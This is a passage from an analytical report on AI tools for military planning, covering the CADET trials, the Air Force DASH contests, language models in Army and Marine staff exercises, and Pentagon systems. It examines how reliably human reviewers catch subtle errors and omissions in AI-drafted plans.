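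The officers who used the software changed only 10 to 15% of the entries in its matrix, and Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that they agreed with the rest. But the officers also had trouble understanding the matrix, which was unusually long and detailed. An officer who can't follow a table will leave most of it alone too, so the small number of edits doesn't show how much of the plan anyone had judged. To explain the difficulty, Rasch and colleagues suggested that a matrix may serve well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but badly as an account of someone else's. If so, officers who used to write these tables themselves would find it harder to review one that software had written, even though the format was familiar.

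Careful review was also harder because the software could not update the sketch and statement when officers changed an entry in the matrix, a feature they wanted. After an edit, the commander's map could disagree with the detailed plan unless somebody noticed and redrew the map.

The plans from the two methods led to roughly the same estimates of how long the mission would take and how many soldiers would be lost. The software produced some of those estimates itself, so they were a weak test of its plans. Rasch and colleagues estimated that the tools could save several hours of detailed analysis, though drawing the sketch on a computer might take as long as drawing it by hand. They did not claim statistical validity for a trial this small. Two of the three researchers had a stake in the outcome. Kott worked for the company that by then owned CADET, and Forbus's group at Northwestern University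 had built the sketching program.

A separate experiment compared finished plans more carefully. CADET's developers describe it in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), an account of work done years earlier. They collected sketches from five past planning exercises, along with the matrices that human staffs had made from them, and gave CADET the same sketches. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded both sets of plans without being told that a computer had helped with any of them. The grades for the two sets differed very little.

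Nobody had timed the staffs, but experienced observers of such exercises estimated that each human plan had taken four or five officers three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), also by the developers, describes a planner with CADET as dramatically faster than a staff. Rasch and colleagues thought the whole process could take a few minutes, apart from writing out the order. Because the developers saw CADET as a partner for a human planner, it is fairer to compare the 16 person-hours with the program's running time plus the time a person spends reviewing and correcting its draft. If that person had to understand every entry, most of the saving could disappear.

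Hiding the source of each plan was a strength of this experiment, because officers who disliked computers could not mark down the computer's plans. But the equal grades could mean either that the plans were equally good or that the judges could not tell good plans from bad. The developers could have separated these explanations by planting errors, such as a battalion due in two places at once or a route across an impassable river, and counting how many the judges found. Without such a test, the judges' detection rate is unknown. Nobody tested the plans against a live opponent, even in simulation, so the grades cannot show whether either set would have survived an enemy who did something unexpected. And because people had drawn all the sketches, the experiment compared ways of filling in a plan and left open how well a program could devise one. The US Air Force later set AI against human planners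 in contests in 2025 and 2026.

Two Army laboratories, at Fort Leavenworth and Fort Huachuca, built CADET into larger experimental systems. Rasch and colleagues expected officers to carry such a tool on a handheld device soon. The officers in their trial wanted a simpler tool, with one way to enter a plan instead of two, and tended to avoid the richer features of the program for written statements. CADET was better at drafting plans than at making them easy to read, and the officers needed some kind of animation to follow the result.

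### The piecemeal review of the 2003 deployment

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was criticized for looking too closely at the parts of the deployment plan before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He did not want to approve one large time-phased list of forces, so he had the commander, General Tommy Franks, request them in smaller packages and examined the requests one by one. Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2003 that Rumsfeld had rejected the original package as too big and insisted on controlling the flow of troops himself. Hersh's sources were unnamed Pentagon planners, who were hardly neutral. Army officers also complained that splitting the list had separated combat units from the truck and supply units meant to support them, some of which arrived late.

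Rumsfeld had serious reasons for not sending the whole force with a single order. The government was still negotiating at the United Nations, and such an order would have looked like a decision for war. In Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack* (2004), Rumsfeld explains that he wanted to send enough troops to put pressure on Iraq without discrediting the diplomacy. He thought the existing system offered little between peace and full mobilization, and he did not want to call up reservists before they were needed. He also favoured a smaller and faster force than the older plans had, and maintained that Franks received the forces he asked for.

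Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Sense-and-Respond Logistics* concludes that the deployment moved American troops and supplies to war faster and more efficiently than in any earlier conflict, but adds that logisticians struggled to keep up with such fast operations. The complaint about sequence could still be valid, because a force can arrive in record time even if its trucks arrive last.

Sending support troops late is not always a mistake. In August 1990 Central Command deliberately sent combat units first, with only enough support to receive them, because it feared that Iraq might attack Saudi Arabia at any moment. It made that choice for the whole force, knowing the risk. A reviewer who takes one request at a time may accept the same risk without seeing it. A truck company looks easy to postpone if the request doesn't show which tanks will run out of fuel without it, and several postponements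 that are each sensible can together leave a division stranded.

Civilian leaders were entitled to question the size and timing of the force, and the length of a 40,000-line list is a poor reason to stop them. The difficulty was that they were reviewing the list itself. DART already let planners group lines into "force modules", such as a combat unit with its support, and compare the modules' planned deliveries day by day. A defense secretary who reviewed such modules could still have cut or delayed any of them, and a planner could have rerun the transport simulation after each change. The staff would still have had to work out what the remaining units could do without the ones he removed.

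## The US Air Force's planning contests of 2025 and 2026

In the CADET experiments, people drew every sketch and nobody timed the human staffs. The US Air Force has since made a more direct comparison in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software devised the options itself, and the organisers timed both sides. Three of the experiments took place in 2025, and two more followed in May and July 2026. They produced the best-known figures on how fast AI can draft military plans, and some evidence of how the drafts go wrong.

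### How the contests worked

The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which tests new command software, hosted the contests in Las Vegas. Most of the human participants were air battle managers, who follow a fight on screens and direct aircraft to targets, tankers and bases. Canadians joined the Americans in the first contest, and Canadians and Britons joined them in the third. Four companies and a team of the squadron's programmers wrote software for the first contest, and six companies and the squadron's team wrote software for each of the next three. The Air Force has not named the companies.

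Each of the 2025 contests dealt with one kind of decision. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the Air Force had divided the work of command into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. In DASH-1, the tools recommended whether to attack, send help or do something else when, for example, an unknown ship approached a friendly port. In DASH-2, they ranked the weapons available to destroy a target. In DASH-3, they drafted a whole course of action, adding the tankers, jammers and intelligence aircraft that an attack needs.

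The programmers watched crews work without AI, wrote their tools in a week or two, and revised them after testing them with the battle managers. To measure the software's effect in DASH-1, the assessors had crews fight a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a "similar but not identical" one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). This order favours the software, because the crews had more practice by the second battle. If half the crews had used the AI first, the assessors could have separated the effect of the software from that of practice.

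### The 2025 results

Henley, who writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff, reported that crews in DASH-1 made decisions seven times as fast with the software as without it. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone, and made errors about as often.

The figures for DASH-2 were more dramatic. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiments, told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software ten in about eight seconds. From these figures, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times as fast per course of action. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, put the gain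 in speed at only sixteen-fold and the gain in the number of solutions at thirty-fold. The two officers may have been describing different tools or timing different things.

The 400-fold figure covers only drafting. The sevenfold figure from DASH-1 includes the time crews took to read what the software offered and decide, so it is probably a better guide to how much faster a headquarters would act.

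In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and one change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the software overtook the crews on quality as well. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools needed less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met the same criteria. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant statements that language models sometimes produce.

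### An infrared weapon on a cloudy day

A few days after the Air Force announced the DASH-2 results, General Claude said that the software's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, in which the software might match a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. Cloud blocks much of the heat such a weapon detects, so the weapon may never find its target.

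A reviewer could easily miss this error. The aircraft can carry the weapon, the target is within range, the timings add up, and nothing written in the plan is false. To catch the error, a reviewer would need to know how the weapon finds its target, think to check the weather, and have a current forecast. General Claude described the errors overall as being of this kind, and Breaking Defense remarked that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. An obvious error, such as sending tanks on an air mission, would be much less dangerous because anyone would reject the plan.

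The tools also proposed equipment that the battle managers did not know well. DASH-2 included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyberattacks. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a particular reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He valued the software for suggesting things he would not have thought of, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A person without that training will have trouble judging whether such suggestions are feasible.

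The software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made the battle managers more confident. It is unclear whether the reasons also made them better at spotting bad options, since explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias. Some faults also produce no output for a reviewer to check. One of the battle managers, Captain Steven Mohan, said the tools sometimes failed to recognize a message, and a crew that looked only at the software's suggestions could miss the request altogether.

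General Claude expected later versions to take such factors into account, since the programmers had not had time in two weeks to build in "checks and balances". Until then, he said, a person would have to confirm that each plan was viable.

### How far to trust the 97%

Ohlund gave most of the caveats about DASH-3 in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, covering everything from the commander's general intentions to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The crews had an hour to solve problems under deliberate pressure. Some of the problems, such as protecting a Navy ship adrift without power or investigating a strange radio signal, were well outside their training. One participant was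 an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The performance data were also unfamiliar, because the real figures are secret and the organisers had to use approximations.

The 48% figure comes from people doing unfamiliar work in a hurry. An experienced staff planning ordinary air strikes would probably do better, though nobody has published a figure for that.

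The software achieved the 97% with a good deal of human help. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a standard format, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Richards and Arrington (2026) make the same qualification in *The Machine Staff* and add that experienced planners still had to finish the job. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat this preparation whenever the data changed. A mistake during preparation, such as entering a missile's range in miles instead of kilometres, could spoil hundreds of plans at once.

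That score also comes from the best of seven tools, and it is compared with a single figure for the human crews. The Air Force has not said how the other six tools or the best crew did. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of the 13 decisions in battle management.

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* quotes the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, describing weather as a problem for the crew to talk through and perhaps a hard one to code. The rise from 70% for one tool in DASH-2 to 97% for another in DASH-3 therefore does not show that the software had stopped choosing infrared weapons on cloudy days.

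It is unclear exactly what "viable" meant. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who came to trust the tools, called some of their output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. She may have used a weaker tool than the best one, or the graders may have passed plans that were sound in outline but still needed work. In the second case, plans from a tool that scored 97% could still need a lot of correction.

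The Air Force judged the contest itself. The team that ran the experiments had also developed the scheme of 52 decisions they were based on, and it hoped to use the results to decide what software to buy. Its public accounts of DASH-3 omit the number of plans graded, the grading rules, and whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine. CADET's developers had hidden the source of each plan from their judges.

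The most important omission from the published results is the validity of the plans that crews approved after reading the software's drafts. All the published validity figures describe either what people drafted alone or what the software drafted, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell how many of the bad options people caught. The Air Force may well have the data, because Henley states that the final demonstrations in DASH-2 compared the quality of decisions with and without the software.

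### Checking 6,000 options or only 20

The two most productive tools in DASH-2 each offered about 300 solutions per problem, or 6,000 for the 20 problems. If checking a solution takes two minutes, which is optimistic if the reviewer has to look up the weapon and the forecast, checking all 6,000 takes 200 hours. A headquarters would need 200 reviewers to check one tool's output within an hour. One reviewer could check the software's top-ranked option for every problem in 40 minutes.

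Most of those 200 hours would be wasted, because the commander needs only one or a few valid solutions to each problem. If 70% of the 6,000 solutions are valid, there are about 4,200 valid ones, or 210 per problem. Ohlund told Henley that machines explore many courses of action and only some are executed. There is therefore a strong case for checking only the top choice, provided that the ranking is good.

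Ohlund said that the tools ranked their options by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. Such a ranking puts the most desirable option first, but that option may not work. If an option's rank is unrelated to its validity, about six of the 20 top choices will be invalid when 70% of options are valid. At 90% validity, about two will be invalid, and at 97%, usually one or none.

The ranking could also make things worse. A program that ignores cloud won't rank an infrared weapon lower because of it. If that weapon is close to the target and very accurate in clear weather, the program will rank it first even on cloudy days, when it fails. The flight-planning computer of the 1990s made a similar mistake when it favored a gap between two storms because the forecast showed smooth air there.

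When reviewers reject a top choice, they have to check the next one. If errors were scattered at random among the options and reviewers caught every error, they would need about 1.4 checks to find a valid solution to each problem, or 57 minutes for all 20. But options from the same program tend to share its mistakes. If clouds rule out infrared weapons but the first 15 options for a problem all rely on them, a reviewer who rejects them one at a time needs half an hour for that problem alone. An expert would see after the first that the other 14 fail for the same reason. A program could also filter them out, if someone has given it the forecast and a rule about clouds.

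Under this policy nobody looks at the other 299 options for each problem. A much better one may be in 40th place because the software's ranking didn't reflect the commander's priorities. A reviewer who finds the top choice acceptable has no reason to look further, so the ranking largely determines which option is chosen. Ohlund, quoted by SIGNAL Media, calls this way of working having a human "on the loop". The computer recommends and ranks the options, and the person "will then just make some final decisions".

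A headquarters could quickly test a ranking before relying on it. Checking 100 top-ranked options and 100 picked at random, at two minutes each, takes less than seven hours. If the top-ranked options pass no more often than the others, the ranking does not help keep bad plans from the commander. A proper test would need longer checks by people who know the weapons well, but at 20 minutes per option, four experts could finish in a little over two working days. The Air Force has published overall validity rates for some tools' recommendations, but no separate rate for the ones ranked first.

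### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the previous year's three tasks into one sequence and called the event MASH, adding "Multi-" to the front of the name. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. Different companies wrote the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

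Linking tools also allows an error in one to pass into the next. If each of three linked tools were right 90% of the time, and no later tool corrected an earlier one, 73% of the finished plans would be free of error. The 90% is hypothetical, because the Air Force released no accuracy figures for MASH. Such errors may also be harder to spot. A plan to sink a ship can have the right missile, enough fuel and good timings even though the first tool should never have recommended attacking that ship.

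Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the crews in May as "expert evaluators". They looked for weaknesses in the software's reasoning and reported them to developers seated right behind them. This is the closest the series has come to testing human review, and the crews must have found many faults. But reviewers find faults more easily when that is their job than when several requests are waiting and a target is about to move out of range.

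Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a task that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier took about ten minutes with the tool, so they could do five or six in the same time. If the software took only seconds, as in 2025, people spent nearly all of those ten minutes reading, choosing and coordinating. Ten minutes is enough to check one plan usefully, but no one has reported how much of that time the crews spent checking. Some of the gain may have come from a week's practice. The crews submitted more and better courses of action in the second week, after the developers had changed the tools and the crews had got used to them. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published in July, that analysis of the data was continuing.

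The Air Force Research Laboratory helped lead the next DASH, in July 2026, and its staff collected data on the operators' workload. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes the laboratory's Elizabeth Frost, who concluded that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Vendors and operators could see measurements of each run, with and without AI, in real time. The account contains no workload scores or accuracy figures.

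A lighter workload could help or harm review. Operators might use the spare attention to ask about the weather over the target, or they might feel less strain because they had stopped reading the drafts closely. Scores on a workload questionnaire would look much the same in both cases, so the laboratory would have to compare them with the number of bad options each crew approved.

In the July scenario, the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, changed while the crews were working. This made review harder in a realistic way, because a plan that was lawful when the software drafted it might no longer be lawful when someone approved it. Ohlund also wants future experiments to pose problems with no perfect answer, where people must weigh one risk against another. Those problems would be closer to war but harder to grade as right or wrong.

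### Better drafts and untested reviewers

Taken at face value, the DASH-3 results suggest that AI plans now need less correction than human ones. Of the plans people drafted, 52% were not viable. Reviewers would have had to catch about 94% of those to leave as few bad plans as the best tool produced without review. The invented staff at the start of this report caught 86% of errors and spent three hours on each plan. Leaving out the weather does not obviously reverse the result either. If bad weather had ruined a tenth of the viable plans on each side, 87% of the best tool's plans and 43% of the human ones would still have been viable.

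The same results can also be read as a warning that review is now the untested step, because the people who would check the software's plans made plans of their own that failed half the time. How much this matters depends on why those plans failed. People who forgot a missile's range in the rush could still be good reviewers if they had the range table and a few quiet minutes, since checking a plan is often easier than making one, but people who did not understand what a jammer can do would miss the same mistake in the software's plan. Crews in DASH-3 faced both difficulties, and the published results do not separate failures caused by haste from those caused by misunderstanding.

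Both readings can be right, and which matters more depends on the quality of the tool. Suppose a crew can draft 20 plans by hand or 100 with AI in the same time, roughly the gain Sochia described. At the DASH-3 rate, about ten of the handmade plans would be bad. A tool that is right 97% of the time would produce about three bad plans in 100, so the crew would be better off even if nobody checked them. The DASH-2 tool, which was right 70% of the time, would produce 30 bad plans, and the crew would have to catch two-thirds of them to get back to ten.

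The two tools would look alike to a busy crew, since both deliver a ranked list within seconds. A headquarters that bought the better one would still need experts to check some of its plans thoroughly, at least to notice when a new type of missile or a badly converted spreadsheet had made its plans no better than the other tool's.

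## Language models in staff exercises and headquarters

The software in the Air Force contests drafted short plans for single problems, such as how to attack a ship. A full order for an Army brigade, with all its annexes, is much longer. American officers have been trying out language models on this kind of staff work, in which people and software draft for hours or days. Participants and instructors wrote most of the public accounts, which contain few measurements but describe particular mistakes and how people found them.

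### Three brigade orders at Fort Polk

Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie report that their brigade staff used AI tools to produce three complete orders, each in about 23 hours. The brigade, part of the 101st Airborne Division, was fighting a mock battle at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

When an order arrived from the division, the brigade's higher headquarters, an AI tool picked out the tasks, restrictions and deadlines, and officers checked the result. Within an hour the brigade had sent its battalions a warning order so they could start preparing. A second tool drafted parts of the analysis. The officers then devised the plan themselves at a map. In one case the lead planner talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed his words, and the intelligence and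 artillery officers added details. Half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's standard format. The staff also used AI to keep timelines and tables consistent when the plan changed, something officers had wanted from CADET two decades earlier.

The drafts contained wrong unit names and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Some reversed the phase lines, the lines on a map that troops use to coordinate their movements. Others included plausible names for boundaries or similar markings that were not in the division's order. The captains warn that any one of these errors could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous. The section chiefs, who run the staff's intelligence, artillery, supply and other sections, caught the errors because they refused to treat the drafts as already checked.

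The captains credit training and discipline, but the chiefs probably also had the advantage of already knowing the plan. An officer who has heard the planner put a battalion north of the river will notice if a draft puts it south. The chiefs could compare the draft with their own memory and the division's order, neither of which came from the model.

A careful reader could find all the reported errors by comparing the draft with the division's order or a map. None was a false belief about the enemy or the state of the roads. The drafts may have contained no such errors because people had supplied the ideas, or they may have contained some that nobody noticed. The captains list the errors the chiefs caught but give no count, so the detection rate is unknown.

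The time saved is uncertain too. The captains write that 23 hours is much faster than most brigades manage, but they give no figure for their own brigade without AI. The Army's rule is that a headquarters should take at most a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates. If the brigade had 69 hours in total, using 23 would leave its battalions 46. The extra time helps review, because battalion officers read an order closely when they have to carry it out, and they may spot errors the brigade missed.

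An officer named Bell, whose unit trained at Fort Polk in April 2026, may be describing the same exercise. He told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI had cut the time needed to produce a warning order to less than half an hour. His staff used the time saved to war-game the plan against a likely enemy, so faster drafting seems to have led to more checking in this case.

Bell did not find AI helpful for devising courses of action, and the three captains deliberately kept it out of that step. However, their executive officer used an AI tool to generate awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. This is less risky than using AI to draft orders, because a bad question wastes only a minute of the meeting, while a bad paragraph in an order may reach the troops.

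The captains concluded that AI should support a staff without replacing the commander's judgement. They want every brigade to keep one current version of its documents and to name the person who checks each type of document. They think a brigade that adopts the tools without these rules is worse off than one that does not adopt the tools.

### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that let AI software devise its plan. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs, which manage Army forces across a region, played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it.

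The plan the players received looked valid but didn't account for resource limits. Thirty minutes into the game, they realised that it could not work. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost.

This was a simple feasibility error. A reviewer with a list of the available forces could have found it before play began, without special insight into the enemy. The players found it by trying to carry out the plan, and finding an error that way would do much more harm in a war than in a game. Wilcox and Metcalf believe that the first suggestion anchored the team's thinking, much as the early route suggestions influenced the airline pilots.

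In another exercise that month, students training as Army strategists wrote American policy for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply follow it. But neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it dropped out of the news.

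Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that language models cannot reason beyond precedent. One exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. The exercise is more useful as an example of a check that was not independent. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so a model working from those papers had little to prompt it to raise the subject. The facilitator had read other classes' proposals and knew what was missing.

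Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The US Army War College has since given newer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini its oral examination in strategy, and both earned an A-minus. A current model might well have kept track of the resource limits, but it might also have made the players more likely to defer to it the next time it was wrong.

### Marine students and their specialties

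In a longer trial, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a tool that could run various language models during four planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) examines how the students used it, based on surveys and the vendor's usage records. Chapa taught at the college and Cantu had just graduated from it.

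Students used the tool most while analysing the mission at the start, and less as the plan took shape. They also used it more outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much more eager to consult it when playing a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and they often found its answers redundant.

The students therefore relied on the tool most where they were least able to judge its answers. The artillery officer would probably notice a wrong range for a howitzer, but he might accept a wrong estimate of how much fuel a division burns. Using the tool for fuel estimates was sensible, because he could learn more from it about fuel than about guns. But a headquarters should have a supply officer check his estimate before anyone uses it.

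The students checked the output themselves, and Chapa and Cantu published no figures for errors or time saved. Chapa and Cantu judged the trial by whether students learned to work with the tool. They were disappointed that students so often turned to each other instead, and they recommend requiring teams to bring in AI output at fixed points in the planning process. But consulting each other looks valuable for review, since a colleague from another branch has knowledge that the model may lack.

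The fixed points could help too, if students do their own work first. Chapa and Cantu suggest that planners compare their own analysis with the AI's recommendations. This approach resembles the critiquing program that helped blood-bank technologists. Marine Corps University, which includes the college, has a similar policy for academic work, which lets people use AI to refine their writing but forbids them to replace their own foundational analysis with it.

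### Why long drafts are hard to check

When a tired captain does not know a boundary's name, he leaves a gap or writes a question mark, so the next reader sees the problem. At Fort Polk, the software filled such gaps with invented names that looked just like the real ones, a problem the captains call "hidden confidence".

Omissions are even harder to catch. If the first tool had missed one of the division's tasks, the brigade's order could still have read smoothly. To find the omission, a reviewer would have to reread the division's order, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

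A list of required contents helps reviewers notice what is missing from a plan. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models plan military operations, using yes-or-no criteria that are each tied to a passage of American joint doctrine. It scores critical omissions separately from other faults. It also distinguishes between points that a model can extract from its source documents and points that it has to combine or infer. A staff could give its reviewers the same kind of list and tell them to spend most of their time on the inferences. The list would cover only what its writer thought of in advance, so it would not have caught the omission of Taiwan unless the writer had included Taiwan in it.

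The annexes of an order also have to agree with one another. An order with a main text and nine annexes has ten documents, which make 45 pairs to compare. At ten minutes per pair, checking them all would take seven and a half hours, about a third of the time the Fort Polk staff spent on a whole order. Software can do much of this comparison.

Agreement between annexes is weaker evidence that they are correct when one model has written them all. When separate staff sections write the annexes, a misunderstanding often shows up as a contradiction. For example, the supply officer may think the attack starts at four while the artillery officer thinks six, and somebody asks which is right. But if a transcription tool mishears the start time and a model copies it into all ten documents, they will all agree on the wrong time.

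The third difficulty is that reviewers who did not do the analysis may not know what to ask. An officer who spends four hours working out how much ammunition can reach the front by dawn learns that the answer depends on one bridge, but a reviewer who sees only the final tonnage has no reason to think of the bridge. This may help explain why the Fort Polk staff, who had devised their own plan, caught errors that could have been fatal, while the War College team took half an hour to notice a basic one. The two groups had different tasks and tools, so the comparison proves little, but it fits the flight-planning result that pilots looked harder at the storm when they drew the route themselves.

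### Systems in service

The Pentagon is trying AI for planning without waiting for better evidence. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial firms for the Pentagon, chose Scale AI in March 2025 to lead a prototype called Thunderforge for large-scale military planning, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The Indo-Pacific and European commands were due to receive it first, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that by June the Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge to simulate and assess courses of action in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise.

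Scale AI describes Thunderforge's automated work as "always under human oversight". The phrase doesn't specify who reviews what, or for how long. Elsewhere Scale AI argues that commanders who manually review "every data packet" create "a fatal bottleneck", and that they should set the goals and direct the software's logic instead. The company has a point, since nobody could review every piece of data, but someone still has to decide which pieces a person should check.

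Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a promotion for an e-book, tells commands that AI agents can cut planning time by 36% and offers results from Thunderforge. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about the e-book, the figure comes from tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". It applies only to mission analysis, an early step, and the output was at least as good as that of control groups. If mission analysis took a hypothetical quarter of planning time, a 36% cut in that step would shorten the whole job by 9%.

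A test with control groups would be better evidence than any of the exercises above, so it would be worth publishing in full. In a paper on wargaming, Scale AI itself complains that AI experiments are "weakly instrumented" and yield too little comparative evidence.

The one wartime account is Vincent (2026), *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. When the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, put data specialists on its operations floor. They built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. One summarised the previous day's movements and delays for the commander in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, estimated that four or five people had previously spent hours on this. Another searched State Department cables for news that affected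 the command, such as restrictions on bases and overflight.

These tools supply the facts for plans, so their omissions can become planning errors. If the second tool missed a cable saying that a country had closed its airspace, planners might send aircraft through it, and nothing in the summary would look wrong. The command could estimate how often the tool misses such cables by having a person read a random sample of the cables each day.

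Agent Network, which the Pentagon (now the Department of War) launched in June 2026, works closer to combat. It uses agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department promises commanders options "within seconds", along with rigorous testing and oversight. It also states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. These assurances are clearer about authority than about review, because a commander can be in charge of a decision without having checked the information behind it.

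The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, which has given military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots since December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher count from another official. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the system by the spring.

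Officials describe GenAI.mil as an office tool, and according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), they said they did not want its models used for combat. But they expected Northern Command to use ChatGPT for planning and disaster response, and logisticians to draft transport requirements with it. These requirements go into the same deployment lists that DART once searched for errors. The Pentagon also plans to put such models on its secret and top-secret networks.

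The rules make the user responsible for all review. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) requires everyone to verify any output before official use, and holds the user accountable for the resulting product. Earlier Marine guidance, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), told users more bluntly to "distrust and verify all outputs". These rules make clear who is responsible, but they don't give that person more time or a second reader. The Pentagon's publicity may also weaken them. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) says that a link to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable", and users who believe that have little reason to check.

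Agents add to the review load because they can produce drafts without a new request each time. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network described the enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents but admitted that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

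### Whether staffs should shrink

If software can do the groundwork, a headquarters may need fewer people. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the American staff system dates from Napoleon and is too slow, and that China could cripple large, centralised headquarters with missiles and electronic attack. An essay by an Army reserve officer, published by American University (2025), adds that staffs have grown so large that coordination is a burden. On this view, AI agents would take over routine tasks and leave a smaller group of experts to make the decisions that need judgement.

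The danger of attack is a strong reason to shrink headquarters, because a small one is easier to hide and move and so more likely to survive to review plans. The evidence that fewer people could do the work is mostly about speed, such as the Fort Polk orders and the 15-second summary. In *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026) also cite a study in which trained AI users finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. Performance rose by 43% among people who had been below average and by 17% among those above it. Silver and colleagues expect AI to make planners less dependent on individual expertise.

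That may hold for drafting, but people who can produce a good plan with AI's help may still be unable to tell when the AI is wrong. The same study found that untrained users did poorly when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make the opposing argument in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that officers learn to grasp a military situation at a glance through practice, and that deferring to machines erodes this ability. They add that when people all rely on the same models, they lose the variety of views that would reveal what the models miss. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to stop and work without AI whenever they lose their grasp of the plan. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) wants the Pentagon to automate much of its paperwork, but warns that too much automation will weaken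 critical thinking and leave nobody clearly accountable.

These writers offer more reasoning than data, and the best support for their view is indirect. In the mammogram study, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists much more than very experienced ones. The section chiefs at Fort Polk presumably learned to write orders before they had AI to do it, which may be why they recognised the bad orders it wrote.

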